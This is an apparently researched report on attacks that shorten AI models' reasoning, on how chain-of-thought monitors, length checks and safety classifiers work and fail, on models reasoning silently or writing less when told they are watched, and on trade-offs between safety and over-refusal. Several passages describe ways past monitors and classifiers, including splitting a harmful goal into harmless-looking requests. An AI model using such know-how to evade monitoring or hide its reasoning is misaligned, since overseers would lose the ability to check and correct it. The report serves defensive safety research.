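OpenAI monitors every external GPT-6 Astra request that uses tools for misaligned behaviour, despite what it calls a "significant compute cost". The monitoring is asynchronous, so an alert could arrive after the agent has acted. Counting tokens takes almost no compute and could be used to put a risky action on hold while the slower check runs.

### What token counts miss

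A minimum-length monitor catches only attacks that shorten the thinking. It would miss most of the other attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tested, even successful ones, because they left the length roughly unchanged. Detecting "nerd sniping", which lengthens the thinking, would require an upper threshold.

Length is also a weak measure of reasoning quality. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes several abnormal patterns that appeared when an automatically optimised attack targeted the reasoning of a model trained to reason about safety. In one, the reasoning never finished. In another, the model reasoned without considering the harmful content, and such reasoning could easily pass a length check.

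For the same reason, a model can meet a minimum amount of reasoning with useless text, such as the repetitive loops that budget forcing sometimes causes or work on a harmless puzzle that the attacker supplied. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they only increased the compute and didn't try to teach the models to use it wisely. They consider such teaching a promising area of research.

A monitor can instead examine what each step of the reasoning does. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) sorted errors in 2,429 pieces of reasoning into six categories, covering natural mistakes and four kinds of attack. When an attacker planted a ready-made answer in the prompt, 67.0% of the errors were premature conclusions and 24.5% were calculation errors. A length monitor is meant to catch premature conclusions, but the calculation errors could occur in reasoning of normal length, where only a monitor that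 read the steps would find them.

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters, and that is becoming less certain. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

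One of these properties is that models need to write out hard reasoning. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15–40 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

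A model that can do more work silently should lose less when an attacker cuts its written reasoning. But its token count then becomes a poorer guide to how much it has thought, so both a minimum token count and a length monitor become less meaningful. Written reasoning still matters, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 points lower on *Humanity's First Exam* at low effort.

The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which every developer wants. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model can run its data through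 the same layers several times before producing a token, so two answers with equal token counts may involve very different amounts of computation. A provider could measure the computation directly, but that wouldn't show what the model used it for.

Monitoring may shorten the reasoning it measures. 凤凰网科技 reports an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were monitored. If a provider set its thresholds on unmonitored runs and then mentioned the monitor in the system prompt, it could get many false alarms.

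## Making a model safe when it thinks little

Some requests will get little thinking even if a provider stops every "think less" attack. People choose Instant because they want a quick answer, and a model may skip its reasoning when a dangerous question looks easy. A provider therefore needs to know how its models behave with very little thinking and have protections that still work then.

### Testing at the lowest setting

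The obvious way to check whether a model is safe when it thinks little is to run its safety tests at low reasoning settings. OpenAI did this for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, testing safety at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment and dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. If thinking makes a model both safer and more capable, both choices err on the side of caution. The safety tests also indicate roughly what a successful "think less" attack would achieve, because an attacker who pushed Sol from Extra High down to the level of Instant would face a model whose weaknesses OpenAI had already measured.

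The results were mostly reassuring. Sol scored 1.000 out of 1 against known prompt injections in connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, compared with 0.998 to 1.000 for earlier Instant models. Both models did about as well as their recent predecessors on the jailbreak test, which left out production safeguards such as classifiers. The attacks came from OpenAI's own red-teaming and could adapt and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive", since it is still revising the test. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's responses were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users.

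The perfect injection score at the lowest setting doesn't show whether thinking matters, because extra thinking couldn't have raised it. Harder attacks do succeed. Gray Swan built a more demanding injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and others, and Anthropic reported its results in July. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Every model in that comparison used extended thinking, so this benchmark doesn't show the effect of thinking less either.

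Testing at one setting leaves other gaps too. The lowest setting isn't always the most dangerous. In Anthropic's browsing test, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack with thinking on. A jailbroken model can probably do the most harm at high effort. At that setting, OpenAI measured Sol's capabilities but not how readily it would agree to use them. OpenAI also doesn't describe testing any text designed to shorten the thinking, so its tests provide little evidence about whether such text would be unusually persuasive in its own right.

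A fuller test would run the same attacks at every effort level and report the worst result. A tester would need about 1,800 independent attempts at each of two levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 10% to 13% between them. That seems feasible. Gray Swan's automated attacker already makes 8,000 attempts per configuration in Anthropic's coding test, although they aren't independent because they are spread over only 40 scenarios.

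### What other developers report

Anthropic publishes some prompt injection results both with and without thinking, but its recent system cards don't break them down by effort level. For harmful requests, Anthropic pools results from the two modes when users can choose between them. When thinking is always on, as with Claude Fable 5.1, it reports that mode alone. Pooling can hide a difference between the modes. For example, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful requests, which could be the average of 100% in one mode and 92.68% in the other if the two had equal weight. Anthropic evidently has separate figures for at least some tests, because it attributes an improvement in Opus 5's political even-handedness mainly to the mode without thinking.

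Some of the published comparisons also turned out to be wrong. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Fable 5.1 that Gray Swan had left adaptive thinking on in tests of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking". The newest models think unless the tester explicitly turns thinking off. The error undermines the coding and computer-use comparisons for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which are four of the nine in the earlier table of Claude models. Opus 4.8 is not a Claude 5 model, and Anthropic ran the browsing test itself, so the largest differences in that table still stand. Thinking helped the attacker in two of the five remaining comparisons and hindered the attacker in three. Anyone who wants to test a model without thinking should check the token count as well as the setting.

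Google has published less. VentureBeat found that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, and Google doesn't seem to have published a breakdown by thinking level for Gemini 4. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but doesn't say in its safety overview whether the improvement holds at every effort level.

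### Adding safety text to the reasoning

If a model's reasoning often fails to make it safer, a provider can try to add the missing safety considerations. One group of methods inserts text into the reasoning while the model is running, much as budget forcing inserts "Wait". Ri and colleagues compared three of them:

- SafePath puts a short safety primer at the start of the reasoning.
- PSR interrupts the model at regular intervals and has it reflect on what it has written.
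- SafeRemind adds a reminder when the model's uncertainty about the next token suggests that it is about to settle on a decision.

They tested each method on 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and four classifiers judged the answers. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, which here means how often the model complied with harmful prompts, and then the over-refusal rate.

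| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | Olmo-3-7B-Think | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 70.6% / 21.2% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

PSR did not make Qwen3-8B any safer, and it made gpt-oss-20b slightly easier to attack. The methods worked much better on Olmo-3-7B-Think, but they also at least doubled its wrong refusals. Strangely, all three methods left Phi-4-Reasoning refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. With SafePath, it refused 71.9% of the harmless prompts and 68.1% of the harmful ones. This may be because many of the harmful prompts were disguised and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming. The added text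 seems to have made the model more sensitive to how a prompt sounds, but no better at recognising harm.

The added text also did not make the models deliberate more. Their reasoning usually changed direction less often with it than without it, by as much as 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. The text apparently works by pushing the model towards refusal from the point where it appears. This could help when thinking is short, because the push may need little reasoning after it.

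A provider can also put the safety text in the system prompt, which the model reads before it starts to think. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without its claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while the over-refusal rate rose only from 0% to 0.34%. This is a far better trade-off than any in the table, though Anthropic's single-turn requests were probably much easier to judge than prompts chosen to defeat a model. Cutting the reasoning short can't remove instructions from the system prompt, but it might weaken their effect, because models in the injection tests followed such rules more reliably when they had longer to think. Fable 5.1 always thinks, so Anthropic's figures don't show whether the instructions would work as well with little or no reasoning.

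### Fine-tuning on safety reasoning

Developers can instead train a model on examples of good safety reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested six methods of this kind:

- STAR-1 uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written safety policies.
- SafeKey trains the model to produce a key sentence in which it recognises the danger.
- R1-ACT adds an explicit step that assesses whether the request is harmful.
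- ThinkSafe steers the model towards refusing, collects the safe reasoning it then writes, and trains it on that.
- RAPO trains the model to prefer reasoning with more safety analysis for riskier prompts.
- STAIR combines structured safety reasoning with repeated training on which attempts are better.

The results for three of the four models, in the same format as before, were as follows.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
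|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

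On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut the attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts the model refuses, from 6.0% to 44.6%. On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO similarly cut attack success from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods generally move a model along the trade-off between answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, instead of reducing both errors. A simple check is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. For gpt-oss-20b, ThinkSafe barely changed this gap, from 28.6 percentage points to 28.9, so the model mostly just refused more. For Qwen3-8B, the gap grew from 7.1 points to 24.5, which may reflect some real improvement in telling the prompts apart. But Qwen3-8B refused few prompts of either kind before this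 training, and such a model can widen the gap just by becoming more cautious.

Training can also make a model much less safe. STAR-1 raised the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 26.5% to 71.7%, although it had more than halved the rate on Qwen3-8B. It also reduced wrong refusals on gpt-oss-20b, but the gap between the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts fell by half, so the model became worse at telling them apart. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, and new examples written by other models partly overwrote that training. SafeKey also uses reasoning from outside sources and had nearly the same effect on gpt-oss-20b. R1-ACT made three of the four models easier to attack and increased wrong refusals on all four.

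The trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals isn't inevitable. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses unnecessarily less often, though its overview gives no figures. Commercial developers have far more data and computing power than the researchers behind these methods, and they can add safety training throughout a model's development instead of at the end.

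### Which methods could survive a cut

Ri and colleagues didn't test any of the nine methods with the thinking cut short, so the methods' designs offer only clues about how well they would work in that case. SafePath seems the most likely to work, because the provider's software inserts the primer at the beginning, where it would still be part of the model's context even if the model stopped thinking immediately. PSR can't help if the reasoning ends before the first interruption, and SafeRemind depends on a moment of uncertainty that may never occur.

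Among the trained models, those that rely on a particular reasoning step are probably the most vulnerable to having their reasoning cut short. R1-ACT's assessment of harm and SafeKey's key sentence help only if they appear before the cut. RAPO calls for the most analysis on the riskiest prompts, so a cut could remove the most reasoning on the prompts that need it most. However, all of these methods train the final answer along with the reasoning, so a model may have learned to refuse without the step.

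ThinkSafe and STAIR train a model mainly on its own reasoning. After this training, a probe could still predict a refusal from the first thinking token about as well as before. After training with STAR-1 or SafeKey, the probe's predictions were less accurate. This is a modest reason to expect models trained with ThinkSafe or STAIR to stay safer when thinking is short, but the signal the probe detects may not cause the refusal.

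A developer could train for this situation more directly by pairing harmful requests with empty or unfinished reasoning and rewarding safe answers. The training would need just as many harmless requests that sound dangerous, because thinking reduced wrong refusals in three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested. Without those harmless requests, a model may become safe at low effort only by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

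### Safeguards outside the model

A classifier can block a dangerous action even if the model hasn't thought about it. Anthropic uses two such layers in its agent products. Prompt injection probes check web pages and other tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. A setting called auto mode combines the two.

Opus 4.8 is the best test of whether these layers make up for missing thinking, because its results changed the most between thinking modes. Anthropic measured the following attack success rates.

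| Task and safeguard | Thinking | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, auto mode | On | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browsing, auto mode | Off | 17.8% | 0.08% |
| Coding, probes only | On | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, probes only | Off | 17.44% | 4.11% |
| Computer use, probes only | On | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, probes only | Off | 6.21% | 3.75% |

In the browsing test, auto mode cut successful attempts from about 406 out of 1,290 to one with thinking on, and from about 230 to one with thinking off. It also stopped every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards.

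The coding test is more relevant to a "think less" attack, because that is where turning off thinking helped the attacker. The probes cut the attacker's gain from 10.4 percentage points to 2.0. They stopped 70% of the successful attacks with thinking on and 76% with it off, so their usefulness evidently didn't depend on the model thinking. They were much weaker in the computer-use test, where they stopped only 28% and 40%.

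Auto mode could still be vulnerable despite the zeros in the browsing test. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Safeguards also change over time. In May, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in this test with safeguards and thinking on, according to VentureBeat. The same article reports that developers who call the model directly don't get these safeguards automatically. Unless they add their own, the figures without safeguards apply to them.

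Such protections can also work for other companies' models. VentureBeat also cites Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with an auditor that checks the agent's behaviour. Together, the two cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

### False alarms and weaker replacements

An outside classifier makes its own mistakes, which customers notice. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to raise far fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more than Opus 5's. It accepted the extra false alarms in exchange for a wider safety margin on a more capable model.

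Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measure of how much safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a gap of 5.1 percentage points between them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that its safeguards automatically send many flagged requests to less capable models instead of refusing them. Like a router, this changes which model answers, and the replacement may be easier to attack. For Fable 5.1, the replacement is Opus 4.8, which had the highest attack success rate in the browsing test.

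Anthropic says this switching doesn't reduce robustness on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 took over and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. But five successes are too few to rule out a large difference. The comparison also isn't fair, because the two groups of runs involved different tasks. Most of the switching happened in coding, where attacks rarely succeeded, while most successful attacks came in tasks that involved operating a graphical interface. The four successes against Fable 5.1 also show that paddo went too far in writing that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the replacement model.

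### Attackers who adapt and classifiers that reason

A safeguard that stops known attacks may fail against someone who studies it. Anthropic's browsing attacks came from earlier tests on Opus 4.7, so they measure how well auto mode stops existing attacks, but not how long it would withstand an attacker who could keep probing it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider can suspend an account long before the hundredth.

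Anthropic has also commissioned tests by people who can adapt their approach. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with help from a weaker model, after dividing the work into requests that looked harmless on their own. Those requests didn't reveal the overall goal, so longer thinking about each one probably wouldn't have uncovered it. A classifier that judges one request at a time would miss the goal for the same reason.

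Some classifiers are reasoning models themselves. Ri and colleagues used four classifiers to grade answers, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI built from its open reasoning models. A classifier like this can apply a written policy to an unfamiliar case, but it also reads the attacker's text, which might shorten its reasoning as well as the main model's.

Text that shortens the reasoning of both the model and the classifier would weaken both layers at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack normally gets past the model 10% of the time and past the classifier 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attempts succeed. If the attack also shortens the reasoning of both, raising those rates to 30% and 40%, then 12% succeed. That is 24 times the original success rate against the whole system, although the rate against the model alone has only tripled.

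A provider can reduce this risk by enforcing a minimum amount of thinking in the classifier, which is easier than in the main model because the classifier has only one kind of task. The provider can also pair the classifier with a check that doesn't use reasoning, such as a rule that no agent may pay a new recipient without the user's approval. This rule works the same way however little either model has thought.
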